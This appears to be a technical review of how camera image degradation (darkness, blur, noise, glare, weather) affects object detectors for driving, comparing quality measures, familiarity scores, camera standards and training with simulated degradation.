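Brightness is the mean grey value of the pixels, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and contrast is the standard deviation of those values. The shares of pixels near 0 and near 255 measure under- and overexposure. A common measure of sharpness uses the Laplacian, which for each pixel is

Laplacian = sum of the four neighbouring values − 4 × the pixel's own value.

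The Laplacian is zero where brightness is constant or changes evenly, and large where it changes suddenly. Its variance over the whole image is therefore high if the image has many crisp edges.

The table compares an invented clear image with two damaged copies. The clear image's brightness, contrast and Laplacian variance are close to the averages that *AerialYield-B2D* (2026) reports for 514 greenhouse photographs.

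| Statistic | Clear | Dark | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 110 | 22 | 110 |
| Contrast | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Pixels below 10 | 2% | 12% | 1% |
| Pixels above 245 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Laplacian variance | 1,200 | 48 | 50 |
| Laplacian variance ÷ contrast² | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The dark copy has every pixel value divided by five, which makes every edge five times weaker. Its Laplacian variance therefore falls 25-fold, to almost the same value as in the blurred copy. Brightness distinguishes the two copies, and so does the measure in the last row, which falls only when edges lose sharpness relative to the image's overall contrast.

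No single statistic is reliable. The variance of the Laplacian, for example, rises with noise. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 8 grey levels adds about 20 × 8² = 1,280 to it, so a dark, noisy photograph can score as sharper than the clear original.

### Measuring how familiar an image is

*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 statistics. Five describe the amount and spread of light: brightness, the logarithm of the mean value, overexposure, underexposure and skewness. Colourfulness and saturation describe colour. Contrast, sharpness, total energy and the "spectral centre" (the balance between coarse and fine detail) describe structure. The twelfth is the signal-to-noise ratio.

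The researchers treat each image as a point in a 12-dimensional space and the training set as a cloud of points. They call an image good if it lies where the cloud is dense. They reason that neural networks work well on images similar to their training data and poorly on others.

To measure density they train a normalizing flow, a neural network that assigns each point exactly one new position and can also calculate the way back. During training, the flow learns to bend and stretch the space until the cloud has the shape of a standard bell curve in every direction. The log-likelihood of an image is then

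L = log(stretch) − ½ × (distance from the centre)² − (d ÷ 2) × log(2π),

where d is the number of statistics. The distance is measured after the transformation, and the stretch is the factor by which the flow enlarges the space around that image.

Suppose brightness is the only statistic, and the training images have a mean brightness of 110 with a standard deviation of 30. The flow subtracts 110 and divides by 30, so the stretch is 1/30. An image with a brightness of 110 gets L = −4.3. An image with a brightness of 20, three standard deviations below the mean, gets −8.8, so such images are about 90 times rarer. With 12 statistics, the flow can also detect unusual combinations. For example, a training set may contain many bright images and many noisy images but hardly any that are both.

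Kees and colleagues trained the flow on BDD100K and compared 100 random images from each of three datasets. Test images from BDD100K mostly had high likelihoods. Those from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in Europe, varied more. Many resembled BDD100K, but some were very different. Images from the driving simulator CARLA hardly overlapped with BDD100K. The flow measures any difference from the training set, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor image quality. A rendered image can be sharp, well lit and free of noise and still get a low score.

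In a second test, the researchers altered five random images by adding darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare or a rolling-shutter fault (rows of pixels shifted sideways) at ten intensities. The likelihood fell for all six faults, though at very different rates. Five images are enough to show that the statistics respond to these faults, but not to measure the rate of false alarms.

The researchers then replaced the 12 statistics with features from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. The flow could no longer reliably detect any of the six faults. They conclude that such features are unsuitable for judging image quality, because a recognition network learns to ignore small changes that do not affect an image's meaning.

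### Lowering the confidence threshold for unfamiliar images

The same measure can run while the car is driving. Kees and colleagues set the detector's confidence threshold for each image by

threshold = ½ × tanh(0.15 × (L − 33)) + ½,

and cap it at 0.7. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and 33 is roughly the median log-likelihood of the training images.

| Log-likelihood L | 23 | 28 | 33 | 38 |
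|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.70 (capped) |

In the earlier example with four pedestrians, a threshold of 0.7 leaves only box A in the degraded image. If the image has a log-likelihood of 28, the threshold falls to 0.18. This restores boxes B and D, which fit pedestrians, but also the false box C. Recall rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and precision falls from 1 to 0.75.

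Kees and colleagues justify accepting more false detections to miss fewer pedestrians by arguing that hitting a pedestrian is worse than being hit from behind after braking unnecessarily. A second sensor can also check a false detection, but there is no detection to check when a pedestrian is missed. They limit the argument to highly automated cars, in which no driver is responsible for braking.

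They tested the method on two detectors that they had trained on the pedestrians in BDD100K without augmentation. The table gives averages per image.

| Detector | Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | fixed at 0.7 | 0.428 | 0.996 |
| YOLOv11 | adapted to the image | 0.474 | 0.984 |
| DETR | fixed at 0.7 | 0.605 | 0.366 |
| DETR | adapted to the image | 0.627 | 0.349 |

Recall rose in 377 images, while precision fell in 25 and rose in two. With the fixed threshold, YOLOv11 tended to miss more pedestrians in low-likelihood images, but the boxes it kept were nearly all correct. Lu found the same pattern with simulated noise and blur.

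The comparison is weak evidence that the likelihood is useful. The adapted threshold is never above 0.7, so it can only add boxes, and recall could hardly have fallen. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would also have raised recall, and YOLOv11's precision of 0.996 left plenty of room to lower the threshold. Showing that the likelihood helps would require a comparison with a lower fixed threshold that produces the same number of false alarms. The formula would also lower the threshold for many ordinary images, including more than half of the training set, because it reaches 0.7 only at a log-likelihood of about 35.8.

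Lowering the threshold cannot help if the detector produces no box for the pedestrian, as may happen in a saturated patch of the image. Kees and colleagues also describe the opposite extreme, in which the image is so damaged that the detector constantly reports pedestrians and the car never moves. At some point the system has to stop relying on the camera. Some cars already have related software, such as Tesla's degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when camera visibility is too poor.

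### A learned map of degradations

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, also led by Becker, measures how far an image is from clean images, whereas Kees and colleagues measure how far it is from whatever the training set contains. A small network added to the detector learns a map (the "manifold" of the title) that places images with the same kind of damage close together, regardless of what they show.

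The training needs no condition labels. Software applies the same random chain of degradations, such as blur followed by noise, to two different clean images. The network learns to place these two images close together and images degraded by other chains further away. It also learns to keep enlarged crops of the degraded images, which have lost resolution, apart from the originals. An image's score is its distance from the average position of clean images.

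The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen degraded image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. The table shows results for a mixture of simulated degradations on COCO.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (spread of grey values) | 54.6% | 59.7% |
| Two frequency statistics | 56.6% | 67.9% |
| BRISQUE, a standard quality score | 74.7% | 82.5% |
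| Normalizing flow on ResNet features | 49.8% | 73.5% |
| Distance from clean images in unaltered YOLOv10 features | 63.6% | 80.4% |
| Network trained to sort clean from degraded | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| Degradation map on YOLOv10 features | 88.6% | 97.1% |

The fourth row matches the failure Kees and colleagues reported, since a flow on ResNet features does no better than guessing at low severity. But the last two rows contradict their broader conclusion. A detector's features do contain information about image quality, and a network trained for that purpose can extract it. The first two rows do not show that the 12 statistics fail, because the test used only one or two at a time, without a flow. No test has compared the two methods on the same images.

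If the alarm threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean images, the map misses 26% of degraded images at severity 1 and 9% at severity 5. The map works less well on real weather. For heavy rain in BDD100K, AUROC was 65% without simulated weather in the training set and 89% with it. Across three datasets with real rain, snow or fog, AUROC ranged from 64% to 91% without simulated weather and from 72% to 97% with it. The monitor adds only 0.67 ms per image.

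The map could barely detect darkening without noise at the first four severity levels, where AUROC stayed near 50%, but AUROC jumped to 98% at the fifth. These misses may do little harm, because the detectors that Pettersen and Zhu tested kept working under noiseless darkening until the image was nearly black. Noise, which accompanies real darkness, was easy to detect even at severity 1.

### Unfamiliar images can be easy and familiar ones hard

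Both methods assume that distance from a reference is related to detection performance. The evidence for this is good for averages but weak for single images. Across 24 simulated degradations at five severities, those that the map recognised more easily also tended to lower mAP more, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The ordinary correlation, which also depends on the size of the loss, was only 0.41. The map had been trained on the same kind of degradations, which probably helped. The paper warns against treating the score as a forecast of failure, whereas Venkataramanan and colleagues designed their predictor to give such a forecast.

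Studies of image compression differ in a similar way. *Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection* compared 17 quality metrics with average precision on increasingly compressed images from driving cameras. Several correlations exceeded 0.7, and a retrained BRISQUE exceeded 0.97. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) analysed almost 40 metrics and found none practical for judging detection on compressed video, with correlations of only 0.21 and 0.24 for a YOLOv5 detector on COCO. One likely reason is that average precision summarises a whole set of images, which averages out the differences between scenes. Metrics that the second study trained on detection results predicted detection fairly well, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89.

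Training on a degradation can make it much less harmful, as the idea of familiarity predicts. In *SS-SFR*, Jakab, Braun and colleagues (2024) blurred 2,126 rendered street images from the Virtual KITTI dataset at three strengths. They trained three detectors separately on the clear set and on each blurred set, then tested each detector on images with the same blur as its training set. Sharpness fell by half, from 0.245 to 0.119 cycles per pixel, but mAP changed by less than 2%. The blur was probably stronger than the measured sharpness suggests, because a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels should by itself limit sharpness to about 0.06. However, the images are video frames, so the test was too easy if neighbouring frames were split between the training and test sets.

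Training on similar images cannot restore information that the camera did not record. In *Same Scene, Different Pipeline*, Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues (2026) processed raw night images in 21 ways, added two versions of the raw data, and retrained four detectors on each, producing 92 models. Changes of gain and gamma (the curve that brightens dark areas) made little difference after retraining. But detection still declined with distance, up to the limit of 75 m, and no setting reversed this. A distant pedestrian at night can therefore be hard to detect even for a model trained only on night images.

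The same experiment shows that difficulty depends on the detector. Over the range of colour saturation, YOLOv8m lost 26.2 points of mAP and Faster R-CNN only 2.2. A statistic computed only from the image would produce the same warning for both detectors.

Averages over a whole image also miss local damage. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 0.11% of the area. If glare turns that pedestrian from a grey value of 100 to pure white, mean brightness rises by only 0.17 grey levels. Kees and colleagues acknowledge that local quality may matter more for pedestrians and plan to measure it within each detection box, but this would leave out pedestrians the detector missed. Calculating the statistics separately for each part of the image would avoid this problem.

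Whether an image counts as familiar also depends on which images the developer kept in the training set. BDD100K has many night images, so the flow may assign a high likelihood to an ordinary night scene even though detectors do worse at night. *X-World 1.6* (2026), a system that generates driving video, excludes recordings with overexposure, dirt on the lens or strong colour casts from its training data. If a developer filtered a detector's training set this way, glare would be unfamiliar and the flow could correctly warn about it, but the detector would have had no chance to learn from such images.

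Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026), in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, also remove poor images from the test set. They report 93.8% accuracy in recognising traffic signs, against 77.5% for the best competing method. Part of this gain may come from an easier test. If a network recognises 95% of signs in 80 clear images and 40% in 20 poor ones, dropping the poor images raises its accuracy from 84% to 95% without improving the network. A car still has to drive when its camera images are poor, so accuracy on the filtered test may overstate accuracy on the road.

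### What the IEEE standard measures

Engineers can also measure the camera before it records any road images. IEEE (2025) published the standard IEEE 2020-2024 for this purpose. Its working group had published the white paper more than six years earlier. Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists seven groups of performance indicators, and Image Engineering's *IEEE-2020* describes most of the laboratory tests. Both companies sell equipment or software for such tests.

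| Indicator | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Spatial frequency response | how much fine detail the camera preserves |
| Flare | light in the image that does not come from the object shown there |
| Noise | unwanted variation in the camera's output |
| Dynamic range | ability to record bright and dark areas together |
| Contrast indicators | how accurately and consistently the camera separates contrasts |
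| Flicker | response to pulsing lamps |
| Geometric calibration | accuracy of positions in the image |

The list covers glare and noise, which Vonderhaar and colleagues left out of their audit, but it has no separate indicator for motion blur. The tests use charts and controlled lamps, so they measure the camera rather than the images in a training set. According to *Measuring Natural Scenes SFR of Automotive Fisheye Cameras* (2024), the sharpness of many public driving datasets is unknown. Engineers can estimate it from slanted edges in ordinary scenes, as Jakab and colleagues did. They found horizontal edges in Virtual KITTI slightly sharper than those in the real KITTI images (0.234 cycles per pixel against 0.20 to 0.22).

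Research has linked only some of the indicators to detection performance. In *ISP Tuning for Improved Image Quality in Machine Vision*, Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2024) tested two indicators from the draft standard. Sharpness was the better predictor, and precision rose with it for some detectors. Contrast transfer accuracy, which measures how well a camera reproduces contrasts, was a poor predictor. Added noise and edge enhancement gave similar contrast scores but different detection scores. However, sharpness is insufficient as a test of windscreens, according to *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*.

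A measure that combines several image properties may predict detector accuracy better. *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance* (Geever, Brophy and colleagues, 2026) tested Shannon information capacity, which uses sharpness, contrast and noise to estimate how many bits each pixel can carry. Its mutual information with the accuracy of a YOLOv10 detector was 1.66 bits, against 0.49 bits for sharpness alone. Accuracy stayed roughly constant above a capacity of 0.25 bits per pixel, which could become a minimum requirement for a camera. But the researchers used a simulated chart of people and cars and varied only blur and contrast, so the figure may not hold for real streets, noise or glare. The measure is not on Imatest's list of indicators, and one of the researchers works for Imatest.

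In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024) observe that manufacturers usually judge components and AI models by separate quality standards. The researchers instead judge cameras by how blemishes affect the detector. They simulate dust of different sizes and strengths on the image sensor, measure how much detection worsens, and use the result to decide which cameras a factory should scrap. The same procedure could set a limit for flare or noise measured under the IEEE standard, although a new detector might need a different limit.

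## Training on simulated degradation and testing on simulated degradation

A developer whose training set has too few blurred or dark images can make more with the kind of software that researchers use to simulate degradation in tests. This is a form of augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images. It works well when the training and test images share the same degradation. For example, the detectors that Jakab and colleagues trained and tested on equally blurred images lost less than 2% of their mAP. On the road, a detector will also encounter degradations that nobody simulated, so the value of augmentation depends on how much it helps with those too.

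### How altered images enter training

A training program goes through the dataset many times in small batches. Each time it loads an image, it can, with a set probability, apply a randomly chosen degradation at a random severity, so the same photograph can look different on each pass. If the probability is one half and there are three degradations with five severities each, 100 passes include each photograph about 50 times unaltered and about three times in each of its 15 altered versions. A developer can also store altered copies next to the originals, which takes more disk space but gives every network the same images.

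The severity of the simulated degradation can be picked from a list, drawn from a continuous range or chosen by testing where the detector is weak. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* takes its training images from the range where the detector's precision falls most steeply, such as fog with a visibility of 20 to 50 m. Including weaker fog would add training time and improve the detector little.

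Simulated degradation normally leaves an image's labels unchanged. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe suitable alterations as those that change an image's low-level structure but leave its meaning intact. Blurring a street scene leaves every pedestrian in place, so the original bounding boxes still fit. Lens distortion moves pixels, so the software has to move the boxes as well.

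### Labels for objects that have disappeared

Copying the labels is a mistake when the degradation removes the object. If a simulated glare disc turns every pixel of a pedestrian white, the copied label still marks a pedestrian there, and training penalises the network for not detecting one. The network can reduce that penalty only by guessing from the surroundings, for instance by reporting pedestrians in bright patches beside a pavement, so it will also report them where there are none.

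More training on darkened images also cannot help once the darkening has removed the objects in them. At 99% darkness, a difference of 50 grey levels shrinks to half a level, which rounding may erase. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that their detectors' confidence collapsed near total darkness because the images no longer contained anything to detect.

Deleting a pedestrian's box is also wrong if a faint outline remains, because the network then learns to treat faint pedestrians as background. A developer can instead exclude that region from the penalty calculation, so that the network is not penalised whether or not it reports a pedestrian there. Capping the severity of the degradation is simpler, but one cap does not suit all objects, because a blur that barely affects a nearby lorry can hide a distant traffic sign. Sayed and Brostow pointed out that motion blur can make the correct box ambiguous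 even when the object stays visible.

### Training on stylised images

Michaelis and colleagues augmented their training data by repainting each image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting while keeping the outlines of the objects. This does not imitate any camera fault. The method came from image classification, where it had made networks rely more on shape and less on texture. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, stylised images, or both, and tested it on the 15 degradations of their benchmark.

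| Training images | PASCAL, clear | PASCAL, degraded | COCO, clear | COCO, degraded | Cityscapes, clear | Cityscapes, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 |

Training on both original and stylised images raised the scores on degraded images by 16%, 12% and 41%. The combined set has twice as many images, so longer training may explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because training on stylised images alone also raised these scores on PASCAL and Cityscapes. The detector trained on the combined set still lost more than half of its Cityscapes score on degraded images.

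Training on both ordinary and stylised images brought a similar gain, about 40%, in dense simulated fog. At the highest fog density in Foggy Cityscapes, the detector scored 18.7 when trained on ordinary images, 22.5 when trained on stylised images and 26.2 when trained on both. Fog removes fine texture but leaves large outlines, which is roughly what stylised training prepares a network for.

Michaelis and colleagues also tried using stylised images only to pretrain the backbone, before ordinary training on the detection task. This helped less. The best version raised the score on degraded images from 45.7 to 50.6 for PASCAL and from 15.5 to 16.2 for COCO.

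### Nine simple alterations for a steering network

In 2021, Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, tested whether a few simple alterations can stand in for many complex ones. They reasoned that snow or frost, for example, resembles a mixture of water drops, blur and whitening. Their nine "basis perturbations" are blur, noise, lens distortion and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. Most of their experiments concern a network that receives one image from a car's front camera and outputs a steering angle. Training proceeds as follows:

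1. Software makes copies of the training set at several levels of each alteration. The levels lie closer together where small changes in the images strongly affect accuracy.
2. In each round, the researchers test the current network on all levels and select, for each alteration, the level with the lowest accuracy.
3. They train the network on the nine selected sets together with the clear images, then return to step 2.
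4. At the end they train on clear images alone, and stop if overall accuracy on clear and altered images begins to fall.

Accuracy is the share of steering angles within a tolerance, averaged over six tolerances. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a network trained only on clear images. AugMix is an earlier method that overlays several randomly altered versions of an image.

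| Training method | Clear | Single alterations from training | Combined alterations | Unseen degradations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All altered copies merged | −0.4 | +20.0 | +12.0 | +7.9 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | +15.0 | +15.5 | +8.9 |
| Worst levels | +0.9 | +20.7 | +17.7 | +9.1 |
| Worst levels, extra frequency input | +2.1 | +23.9 | +22.1 | +13.8 |

For unseen degradations, selecting the worst levels was only 1.2 points better than merging everything. The larger improvement came from giving the network the image's frequency content as an extra input, which changes the network's design rather than its training data.

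Some of the "unseen" degradations resemble the training set much more than others. For example, the seven test functions include motion blur, and the network had already trained on Gaussian blur. Accuracy rose by 18 points under motion blur, 13 in fog and 30 under frost, but by only 2 under pixelation, which had barely reduced the original network's accuracy.

Results from a steering network are also a poor guide to how a detector will behave. Shen and colleagues found steering most sensitive to brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise, whereas noise harmed Lu's detector most and changes in brightness harmed it least. When Shen and colleagues applied their method to YOLOv4 on driving images from Audi, the gains were much smaller. Average mAP rose by 3.4 points on single alterations, 4.9 on combinations and 2.9 on unseen degradations.

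### Retraining detectors on the conditions of the test

Pettersen and Zhu tested four versions of a YOLOv5s detector that finds coloured cones for an autonomous racing car at Oxford Brookes University. They used 100 images of race tracks and their own measure, the average intensity at which the detector's output first changes. Training with simulated images of all seven test conditions raised the overall figure from 83.9% to 89.6%.

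| Condition | Without weather training | With weather training |
|---|---|---|
| Sun flare | 65% | 92.5% |
| Brightening | 86.7% | 100% |
| Rain and darkness | — | about 2 to 5 points higher |
| Fog | — | no consistent change |
| Snow | 72.4% | at most 69.7% |

The flare result is the most relevant to driving, because many other experiments leave out glare. But the retrained detector had also received extra images of orange cones, which were scarce in the original training set, so the weather images may not account for all of the improvement. The measure also doesn't compare predictions with the true class, so a detector that labels an orange cone as yellow in the clear image and at every intensity of flare would get a perfect score.

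The racing team trained two further versions, on more simulated images and then on real images of bad weather. Both scored above the original but slightly below 89.6%. Pettersen and Zhu suspect diminishing returns and forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Because each training recipe was tested with only one detector, small differences could also be due to chance.

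A small, varied training set can work almost as well as a much larger one. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* compares two sets of rendered street scenes for training Faster R-CNN. One set had all nine degradations at all severities, in about 238,000 images. The other had clear images, fog, one pixel fault and raindrops, with each degradation only in its most harmful range, in about 15,000 images. Over clear images and all nine degradations, average precision in the city was 75.8 with the larger set and 75.1 with the smaller one. On the motorway it was 89.4 and 88.6. Based on the paper's estimate of the time per training step, training takes about 73 hours with the larger set and about five with the smaller one. Training on fog also prepared the detector for rain almost as well as training on rain did.

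The same detectors did much worse when two degradations occurred together, such as fog and raindrops. A version trained on such pairs did best on them but scored slightly lower on single degradations. Training that applies only one alteration per image leaves out such combinations, including the noise with motion blur that is common at night.

Work from 2026 on current detectors has found similar results, though much of it uses aerial images. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compares three sizes of YOLO11 at five fog severities. Adding foggy images to the training set gave the largest improvement at every model size and made scores vary less with fog severity. Restoration, which means clearing the fog from an image before detection, helped detectors trained only on clear images, but they still scored lower than they did on clear images. It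 made little difference for detectors that had been trained on foggy images.

A better detector design can reduce the accuracy loss that remains after training on simulated degradation. In *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026), researchers trained detectors of vehicles in aerial images with random blur and noise. Under simulated degradation, the ordinary detector kept an average of 92.0% of its score on clear images, while a version that adjusts its processing to the image's frequency content kept 97.1%. Across five training runs of each detector, retention varied by about 0.4 points or less, so chance cannot explain the gap.

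### Why similar degradations benefit most

Mintun and colleagues showed that a network can get better at handling a type of degradation that its training set formally excludes. They trained image classifiers on images altered in several ways, not including motion blur, and then tested them on motion-blurred images. Training with colour changes brought no improvement, but training with geometric changes brought a large one. Their software overlaid shifted copies of the same image, which looks much like blur.

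To measure such resemblance, they ran altered images through a recognition network and recorded how far each alteration shifts the network's internal features on average. If f(a) is the shift from a training alteration a, and F is the average shift from the test degradation, then

distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − F‖ over all sampled alterations a.

They chose the smallest distance over the average because a network needs only a few similar training examples to handle a degradation. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. An audit may therefore not need to require equal numbers of examples of every degradation, at least for simulated ones.

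The researchers then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. The networks tended to do better on degradations closer to the alterations used in training. For 12 of the 15 standard degradations, the rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6. Altered brightness was an exception.

They also built a new test set from ten degradations chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. The two sets are about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives image classification error rates, so lower is better.

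| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | — | — |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. AugMix generalizes better, probably because its wider range of alterations is more likely to include one that resembles a new degradation. These results are for classifiers, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a driving detector, which has to draw boxes around objects, some of them small.

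*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with more realistic degradations. The software uses the distance of each part of the scene from the camera, so fog thickens with distance and sideways camera movement blurs near objects more than far ones. The networks estimate which way each visible surface faces. The table gives their error, and lower is again better. "Refocused" images come from a commercial effects program that simulates defocus.

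| Training | Flat degradations | 3D degradations | Refocused images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset | 7.47 | 6.89 | 12.39 |
| Larger, more varied data | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| Larger data, flat augmentation | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
| Larger data, flat and 3D augmentation | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |

Flat augmentation, which ignores distance, reduced the error by 10% on the flat degradations used in training and by 3% on the 3D ones. Adding 3D augmentation reduced the error on both by a further 8% to 9%. These results support using realistic simulation, and the extra time it takes is modest. Adding distance-dependent defocus to 128 images took 0.87 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform defocus.

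### Benchmarks that share software with the training recipe

According to Becker and colleagues, many detection benchmarks reuse or modify the corruption functions of ImageNet-C. These benchmarks include degraded versions of COCO, PASCAL VOC, Cityscapes and two infrared datasets. Good scores on all five are therefore closer to one result than to five independent ones.

Michaelis and colleagues ask researchers not to train on the 15 test functions, and they supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Mintun and colleagues object that these four closely resemble the test functions. A developer can follow the rule and still tune a recipe on Gaussian blur, but a high score on defocus blur is then poor evidence of how the model will handle an unfamiliar degradation. Mintun and colleagues propose holding out a separate set of dissimilar degradations for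 the final test, as researchers already hold out test images.

They name glare as a possible blind spot of this kind. A detector could do well on the usual benchmarks and fail against a low sun, because neither its training nor the benchmark contains anything similar. A useful final test for a vehicle would leave a whole family of degradations out of training, for example by training on blur and noise and testing on glare.

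### The cost on clear images

Replacing clear training images with altered ones substantially lowers performance on clear images. Training only on stylised images lowered Faster R-CNN's score on clear images by 8 to 15 points, while adding the stylised images to the ordinary ones lowered it by at most 1.7. Mixing several degradations is not enough to prevent the loss. In Shen and colleagues' steering experiment, AugMix lowered accuracy on clear images by 5.2 points, and MaxUp, which trains on the worst of several altered versions, lowered it by 7.8. Merging the altered copies with the clear images lowered it by 0.4. Keeping plenty of clear images in the training set appears to matter more than the variety of degradations.

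Finishing training with clear images also helps in some cases. On a set of about 110,000 driving images from Honda, Shen and colleagues' steering network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on clear images without this last stage and 2.6 points with it. On the smaller Audi set, the stage made almost no difference.

Even a small loss counts, because cars mostly drive in clear conditions. Shen and colleagues' YOLOv4 detector lost 1.1 points of mAP on clear images and gained 3.4 on single alterations. If such scores could simply be averaged over a car's journeys, the retrained detector would be better overall only if more than about a quarter of the images were degraded:

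break-even share = 1.1 ÷ (1.1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.24.

A developer who weights misses by risk might accept the loss at a lower share.

### Larger models and datasets

A larger backbone can improve results on degraded images without worsening them on clear ones. In the 2019 experiments on COCO, it added about 5 points on both. Adding stylised images to the smaller network's training raised its score on degraded images by only 2.2 points and lowered its score on clear ones by 1.7. A better backbone's gain on clear images carried over in full to every kind of degradation except blur.

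Varied data can help even more than augmentation. In Kar and colleagues' test, moving to the larger dataset reduced the error on refocused images by 37%, more than flat augmentation did afterwards. Mintun and colleagues found that a large classifier trained on loosely labelled images had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the dissimilar set. The best augmentation recipe came close on ImageNet-C, with 41.0%, but was 9 points worse on the dissimilar set.

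Recent detectors start from large pretrained models. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) presents Cauvis, which adds learned prompts and a frequency branch to DINOv2, a vision model that Meta pretrained on a large set of unlabelled images. Cauvis scored 35.6 on the degraded Cityscapes images, 6.3 points above Faster R-CNN with the same pretrained model, which therefore scored about 29.3. *GIFT* (2026) reached 43.5. The 2019 detector scored 12.2, or 17.2 with stylised training. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ in many ways, but the rise is far larger than any gain from augmentation in the 2019 work.

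Newer designs do not make up for a lack of such pretraining. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all lost accuracy in a similar way as severity rose. Size alone may not be enough either. In *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for outlining camouflaged objects, a model trained with simulated degradation outperformed models four times as large under the hardest conditions. That model also had a frequency branch and a different training objective, so augmentation was only one of three possible causes.

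## Training on simulated degradation and testing on real road images

A paper on augmentation may show that a detector scores better on simulated degradation, that it scores better on photographs of real bad weather, or that vehicles using it fail less often. Success in one of these does not guarantee success in the next. *Robust ADAS* (2024), for example, puts a network that removes weather effects in front of a detector. It adds fog, rain and snow to KITTI images with software, trains the network to remove them, and tests it on more KITTI images altered with the same software. That test can't show how well the network works in real fog, rain or snow. *DA-RAW* (2023) states that methods relying on synthetic data become less effective in real conditions, where weather is more complex and varied.

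### How much a detector loses without any remedy

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on 3,134 ACDC images of real fog, rain, snow and night. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, mAP fell by up to 62.9% at night. Averaged over the four conditions, the transformer DETR kept 69% of its clear-weather score, the least of the five.

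Average precision fell most for buses and least for cars, but the foggy images contain only 23 buses and the night images only 22 trucks, and each class makes up a quarter of the mAP. Part of the drop also comes from the change of dataset, because ACDC has different cameras and streets. A remedy tested this way may therefore help with the weather, the new cameras, or both.

### How A-BDD adds weather and sun to clear images

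In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated weather and tested them on images of real rain. They started from 1,820 clear or overcast daytime images in BDD100K that have both bounding boxes and a class label for every pixel. Their software produced 35 altered versions of each image, covering seven categories at five intensities each, or 63,700 images in total. The altered images keep the original labels.

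| Category | What the software adds |
|---|---|
| Overcast | weaker colours and a grey sky |
| Dense fog | the overcast effect, with haze and blur that increase with distance |
| Shadow and sun glare | a sun in the sky, stronger colours, shading, and shadows on the road |
| Rain streaks | the overcast effect and simulated falling drops |
| Wet street and lens droplets | the overcast effect and road reflections, plus drops on the lens at the two highest intensities |
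| Puddles | the overcast effect and reflecting patches of water |
| Rain composition | overcast sky, streaks, wet street, lens drops and fog together |

The software uses the pixel labels to locate the sky and road, and a second network estimates the distance of every pixel. To cast a car's shadow, the software warps the car's outline onto the road in the direction away from the sun. This is more realistic than the randomly placed glare disc of Mammen and colleagues. The team chose all the settings by eye.

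A-BDD has no category for motion blur, defocus, noise or darkness. Its developers left out night images because their software was not designed for them.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of images

Assion and colleagues wanted to predict which altered sets would be useful before training on them. They used two measures that researchers normally apply to computer-generated pictures. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, runs both sets of images through a recognition network and compares the resulting features. If each image had only one feature, the distance would be

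FID = (difference between the two means)² + (difference between the two standard deviations)².

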